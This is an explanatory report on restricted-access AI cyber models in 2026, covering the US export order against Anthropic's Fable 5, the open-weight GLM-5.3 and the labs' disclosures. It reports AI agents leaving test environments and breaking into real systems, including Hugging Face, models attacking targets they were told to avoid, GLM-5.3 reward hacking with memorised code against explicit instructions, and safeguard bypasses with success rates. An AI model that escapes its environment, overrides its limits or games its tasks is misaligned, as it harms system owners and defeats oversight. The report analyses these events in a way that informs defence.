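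Small companies can also benefit from OpenAI's models without passing its checks, although they get only what their supplier chooses to offer. OpenAI's partner programme lets security firms such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products. Previously, approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. OpenAI extended the programme in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

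Foreign organisations depend on American companies for access to these models. US officials are also involved in vetting new applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access, according to the iNews24 article, so a foreign power company may need the US government's approval to test its own grid with Anthropic's least restricted models. OpenAI's published criteria do not mention nationality. By June the company had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. All of those countries are American allies, and an agreement with a government does not automatically give that country's companies access.

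### Vetting a customer does not control how the model is used

A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password can misuse an honest company's access to a model. In April, a group used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview. A model can also do damage that its user never intended, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The labs reply that they check more than identity. One of the five parts of OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan is "preserving visibility and control in deployment". The company monitors use and requires individuals to log in with a physical key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses would probably have made an intrusion like the one in April harder, since outsiders with valid credentials would also have needed to connect from an approved network.

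OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task and placed easily hacked services nearby that it was not supposed to touch. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke the rule in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions.

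This greatly improves protection against accidents but does little against a user who lies about which systems the model may attack, because the model will then stay within the false limits the user gave it. Even a violation rate of 0.07% would mean about seven violations in 10,000 runs, so a customer who uses the model heavily still needs to isolate it from other systems.

### Restriction as a sales tier

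A lab that restricts access to its best security model also has an exclusive product to sell. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's effort to win business customers, and OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the cybersecurity software industry to help with that effort. Gartner, a research firm, expects companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. Before the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that OpenAI would pair the model with a security product, much as it pairs its GPT models with ChatGPT.

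OpenAI's rules address part of this objection. Buying a contract does not guarantee access, approved users cannot resell it, and some defenders may qualify for subsidies. But a company can refuse unsuitable buyers and still charge the others a premium, and individuals without a subsidy need a paid plan to use Blue.

How a lab treats its older models might reveal more about its motives. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, it began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red. It could have been relaxing its controls as other companies caught up, or charging most for its newest product. Figures on how many applicants OpenAI rejects, and why, would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

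## The export-control order on Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

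### Three days on sale

A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model at this level. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the preceding month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When a misuse classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic would also keep business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, as *Behold Mythos!* reports.

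Anthropic's relations with the government were already strained before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, then added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

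Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

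Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, logged the end of the model's first release with a script he had written to send it a short greeting every minute or so. The script stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

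### How typing a question became an export

An export-control order requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau doesn't have to consult the public first and that it had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required a licence for supplying the models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

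That wording applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners. Under Lutnick's letter, if a Canadian in Seattle on a work visa had typed a question into Fable 5, Anthropic would have been exporting the model to Canada. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including any it needed to repair the safeguards.

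Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian in Seattle, so Anthropic cut off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take Fable 5 away from Americans too. If Transformer's source is right that officials demanded earlier that day that Anthropic remove both models, that is good evidence for this reading.

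### What lawyers doubted

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

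Neither clearly covers the use of a model over the internet. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

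The government could reply that access gives the technology away, because a foreign lab can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, according to the article, access to a model should not count as a release of controlled technology just because the model can be copied through its answers.

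The government has a better argument if the model's answers count as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, and Just Security makes a similar point about a model that writes code for a missile guidance system. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. This theory could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing to stop such answers.

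The military-intelligence ground is also weak because it covers only certain listed countries, while the letter applied equally to Britain and Japan. Mayer Brown accept that foreign spies might want these models, but know of no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on that basis.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Their views differ less than those phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had also warned that remote use might not count as an export.

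No court ruled on whether the letter was legal, so the government can still send another like it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

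### Was the finding dangerous?

David Sacks, who was advising the administration, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

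Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as narrow and said the company had seen the technique reveal a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

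Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because Fable 5 had only done ordinary defensive work.

These comparisons are persuasive evidence of what Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could have unlocked. Weak models can do easy tasks, so success on an easy task doesn't show whether someone has reached a strong model's most dangerous skills. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published results on harder tasks.

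ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test on which CAISI compared Mythos Preview with other models, could supply the missing evidence. Testers could run it on Mythos 5, on Opus 4.8, and on Fable 5 with and without the bypass, allowing many attempts because attackers can retry. The government had good reason to act if the bypass brought Fable 5 close to Mythos 5's score, but if Fable 5 still did no better than Opus 4.8, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

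The government may have done something similar in private. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. No such evaluation is public. Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and questioned whether the department had held all models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

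Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. The settlement also favours its account, because officials accepted a repair aimed mainly at one technique, which would not have been enough if they believed the safeguards were failing broadly. But officials also had reasons to settle quickly. Sacks had written that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026), and a long ban would have damaged confidence in American AI.

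### The terms of return

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access even after the licence requirement ended.

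Anthropic said its new misuse classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop others. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order is harder to explain, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

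Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, as they did at launch, and users receive a notice. This keeps them from using the stronger model's skills, but Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless its own safeguards intervene, it may give users much the same help, so the fallback does little to prevent the result that Amazon reported.

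The repair, a new classifier, also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. No classifier can separate safe requests from dangerous ones perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many that are probably safe, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifier should then get only low-risk help, not help building exploits. Even before the repair, Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

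Anthropic did not publish how often false alarms happen, so customers cannot weigh them against the benefit. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the relaunch, users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would try to reduce the false alarms.

It also made commitments to the government:

- early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
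- prompt notice of serious bypasses, and its reports on malicious users before publication
- staff and computing power for joint research
- participation in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle

Some of this continued nearly two years of work between Anthropic and officials. Anthropic was also drafting a new proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for a common scale to rate the severity of bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that supports its side, but the government had no published scale. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI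 Down* that the United States also lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. An agreed scale could help officials choose between a quick repair, a partial restriction and a full recall.

### Customers, rivals, investors and allies

Legion said that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). That is a strong claim, because the product had been on sale for only three days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies, whose software might call Fable 5 automatically, to trace those connections and find out which foreign employees could use them.

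Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter to ask the government to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the order deprived defenders of a tool while attackers used others. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, replied that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

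Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts suspected Amazon of a commercial motive. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models. It told Anthropic first, which is evidence against such a motive. OpenAI's Sam Altman said nothing in public about the dispute. Soon afterward, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares earlier in June, after investors valued it at $965 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used a model to estimate that the order had little effect on Anthropic's most likely value, about $1.1 trillion, but lowered the pessimistic estimate. That estimate, for 90 days ahead, was about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according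 to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The order treated allies like adversaries. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, called it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britons from American models. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concluded that allied governments that rely on American AI now depend on a service that Washington can cut off without warning. Foreign competitors used this risk in their marketing. According to Lawfare, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

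Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, assumed that other leading labs were no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so any security benefit from a ban would be temporary.

### Does the order teach labs to say less?

Some observers thought only Anthropic was to blame for the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves", arguing that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

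If Girnus is right about the cause, other labs have a reason to publish fewer test results or let fewer outsiders look for weaknesses, because a business partner's report led to a recall. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, compares this with the old disputes over software flaws, which taught people that silence is also dangerous. If only a few labs know how their safeguards fail, everyone who depends on those labs is exposed without knowing it.

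An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic's publicity had helped make Mythos the standard, but so had the model's abilities, which AISI had measured independently in April. GPT-5.6 also faced a restriction, without publicity like Anthropic's. Officials were angry with Anthropic for other reasons, including the list of foreign partners and the Pentagon dispute. When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. With so many possible causes, this case alone cannot show that Anthropic's candour harmed it.

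Labs have not become noticeably quieter since the order. OpenAI later publicly gave two of its models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and Anthropic kept reporting misuse of Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, which limits how quiet it can be. But outsiders cannot see results that a lab withholds, so the continued announcements are only weak evidence that the order did no harm.

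The argument for holding Anthropic to its own warnings is partly sound. Anthropic had said in April that skills like Mythos Preview's were too dangerous for general release, and it justified selling Fable 5 by the strength of the model's safeguards, so a report that someone had got past them was a fair reason to demand an explanation. Amodei had also argued, in an essay days before the June order, that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous.

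Anthropic had also warned at launch that some bypasses were inevitable. It said it aimed to keep them narrow or make them very expensive to produce, and to monitor for misuse. Holding the company to those statements means testing whether Amazon's technique gave people the dangerous skills Anthropic had described. Recalling the model as soon as anyone gets past any safeguard would go beyond those statements and set a standard that probably no current model could meet.

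A lab gains little by hiding its results if officials test every leading model against the same threshold, but hiding them makes it safer if officials choose their targets from press coverage and competitors' complaints. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary review. That gives labs a strong reason to tell the government what their models can do, but no reason to tell the public.

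## Open-weight models, escaped agents and a delayed release, July to December 2026

In June 2026 the US government could get Fable 5 off the market within a day because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. On 14 August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and that anyone would soon be able to download. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs also disclosed that their agents had left test environments, and in some cases broken into real systems, with no malicious user involved. Vetting customers doesn't help against downloadable models or escaped agents.

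### GLM-5.3

Z.ai withheld the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporters Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who thought the launch showed Chinese practice on open-weight risks "becoming more sophisticated". Still, two weeks is a short head start, since companies often take months to install patches.

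In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them, which is where Z.ai reported the largest gains. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, so all of the improvement came from further training. Other developers can download GLM-5.2 and train it further, though few have Z.ai's expertise and computing power.

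CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 was to the best closed models. In July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6, which could find serious flaws but rarely exploit them.

Anthropic made the comparison with Mythos Preview on 29 September, in an analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results of its two benchmarks:

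| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

On ExploitBench, the two models succeeded in 12.2% and 13.7% of their attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are low, but an attacker with a downloaded copy can keep trying without any company noticing. On the second test, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero, while GLM-5.3 succeeded four times in a hundred. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but this result alone is weak evidence for that.

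An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar page for Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit such a page.

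Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated several machines, and repaired its own scripts. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

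Irregular also found that some benchmarks may exaggerate models' ability to find new flaws. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model got its answer partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was in the program from the start. Irregular had seen closed models use their memory in the same way, so the scores of many models may be inflated.

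### How well the safeguards held

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards using only simple techniques, with success rates from 64% to 100%. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The comparison favours Claude, because part of Claude's protection comes from misuse classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Z.ai described similar layers for GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Only the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model come with the download. Anthropic also had the chance to prepare its own models for simple attacks that it knew about. The comparison is still realistic, because criminals can choose between the two models.

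Attackers may not need to bypass the model's safeguards. Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. CAISI had already found that people who ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines could get around its safeguards.

### A competitor's assessment

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a cheaper model that customers can download threatens that business. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the commercial interests in the dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills, and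 OpenAI has much the same interest as Anthropic.

This is a weak objection to the findings about GLM-5.3's abilities, because several others reached similar findings. Besides CAISI and Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The competitor's motives also matter less because Z.ai was itself advertising the model's skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in 269 projects.

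The objection is stronger against the safeguard figures, since Anthropic chose the techniques and ran the comparison with its own product. It also applies to Anthropic's judgement that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do. Simulated tests can show that the model would help an attacker, but not how many attackers will use it or what they would have used otherwise.

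### The case for open weights

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, six weeks before Anthropic's analysis, it presented the model as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented, according to Baptista and Chen. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. These developers and teams are largely the ones who struggle to qualify for the American labs' least restricted models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

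The best example comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Its staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend the site during the breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders who run their own copy of a model can analyse an attack without the risk that a company's misuse classifier will block them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought this overstated. As an AI company, Hugging Face also has staff who can put such a model to work in an emergency, which a hospital or water company may lack.

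Supporters of open models also have a broader argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest reason to favour them. The export-control order on Fable 5 had just shown how quickly foreign customers could lose access to a closed model.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (bypasses that work on many different requests) in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can still repair or withdraw their models.

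### Earlier than Anthropic had forecast

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later. This was a little over four months after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, and Z.ai released the model's parameters nearly five months after that date.

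One model does not strictly prove the forecast wrong, because Anthropic was writing about many companies. But the first open-weight model matters most to defenders, because anyone can copy it. The security executive Alex Stamos had made a more accurate forecast in April, when he told Platformer that there were "something like six months" left before open-weight models reached this level.

Open-weight models had also been catching up. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That estimate does not include GLM-5.3's improvement. The leading labs had also improved their models, and by Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Vetted defenders could therefore still get a stronger model than the one criminals could download, but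 both now had access to the skill that Anthropic had withheld in April.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, developers gave agents a task in a test environment, and the agents went outside that environment. These incidents had no operator like the spies in Anthropic's 2025 report, who had chosen their targets and deceived Claude into helping.

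*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers made within a few weeks. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, and the independent researchers had studied Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped, and that some of the escaped models hacked real systems while trying to complete an objective.

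The labs disclosed several of these incidents and deserve some credit for that. But Hugging Face knew that somebody was attacking it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that breach secret for long. If an agent enters a system and the owner doesn't notice, the lab may have the only record, and a lab that monitors its agents badly may have none. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum. A lab that reports more incidents than its competitors may have less control over its agents, or it may have looked harder for incidents.

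These cases changed the debate because existing safeguards mostly screened for dangerous people and requests. An employee who gives an agent a legitimate exercise is not dangerous and has not asked for anything forbidden. A staged release doesn't help either while a model is still in testing. The lab has to isolate the model, monitor it, and be able to stop it. It also needs a model that follows its instructions even when breaking them would make the task easier.

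In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory after researchers had explicitly told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the task depended on. It warned that developers could reinforce this behavior if they reward correct answers without checking how the model reached them. Here the broken rule only spoiled a measurement, but a model that behaves the same way might ignore a rule about which computers it may attack.

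AISI's simulated company network had nobody defending it, but Hugging Face did, and OpenAI's agents still got in. The breach makes it harder to dismiss the test results as artificial, though one breach doesn't show how often agents would succeed elsewhere.

Governments had designed their measures with attackers in mind. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed its framework weeks after agents had broken into real companies. The September Joint Commitment addressed the problem more directly because it also covered unintended hacking.

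### HAWK: a broken cipher that nobody used

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

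The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. The attack was arguably more impressive as research than many of the software flaws Anthropic had publicised in April, because specialists had been deliberately trying to break HAWK. It caused less alarm because nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one was in danger and there were no updates to wait for. Anthropic could publish the attack for other cryptographers to check, whereas in April it had asked readers to trust hashes of documents they could not see. The designers had the most reason to dispute the result, so their withdrawal was stronger confirmation than any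 statement from Anthropic.

Standards bodies also invite experts to attack candidate schemes so that weak ones fail before anybody relies on them. Here an AI model took part in this existing process. CyberScoop headlined a commentary on Anthropic's work in this field "a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry". A similar attack on a scheme already in wide use would be much more serious, because replacing the scheme could mean updating every device and program that uses it.

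### More attacks, familiar methods

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, saw GLM-5.3 as a test of April's warnings. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. He cited two examples of exaggeration, the podcaster Rob Wiblin's claim that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster" and Anthropic's warning that the fallout "could be severe".

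A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". It included one flaw named PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service that stores companies' source code. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works. He did not treat that month's theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as strong evidence, because the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

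GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened after a leak in April. When Z.ai released it, software makers had had nearly five months to prepare and to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. They would not have had that time after a leak. A wave of disclosures is also an ambiguous sign, because it can also result from defenders finding and reporting more flaws.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided better evidence of actual attacks. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would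 have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The two agencies described a broad increase, and neither warning depended on a new model or a company's announcement.

The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that the model caused it. The NCSC referred to open models in general, and the trade in resold access suggests that some attackers preferred closed ones. That trade is also a problem for restricted release, because a company that vets its customers may still not know who is using the model.

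The NCSC's judgement fits both Lambert's prediction of an acceleration and Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, which described familiar techniques used at a new speed. The NCSC did not describe a model combining unknown flaws into a new exploit, the danger that had made Mythos Preview famous. Attackers may have little need for such exploits while so many organisations are slow to install patches. Victims of a new exploit are also less likely to discover how the attacker got in, so investigators may be missing some of these cases.

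### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the public release of its latest model to give its researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards. He said the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He wrote that without better safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

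The second reason had played little part in the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had used that model for weeks before the announcement, and the company was mainly worried about what outsiders would do with it. This time, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had also delayed full deployment to its own employees while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train future ones, to give itself some time to notice bad behaviour before it affects a successor.

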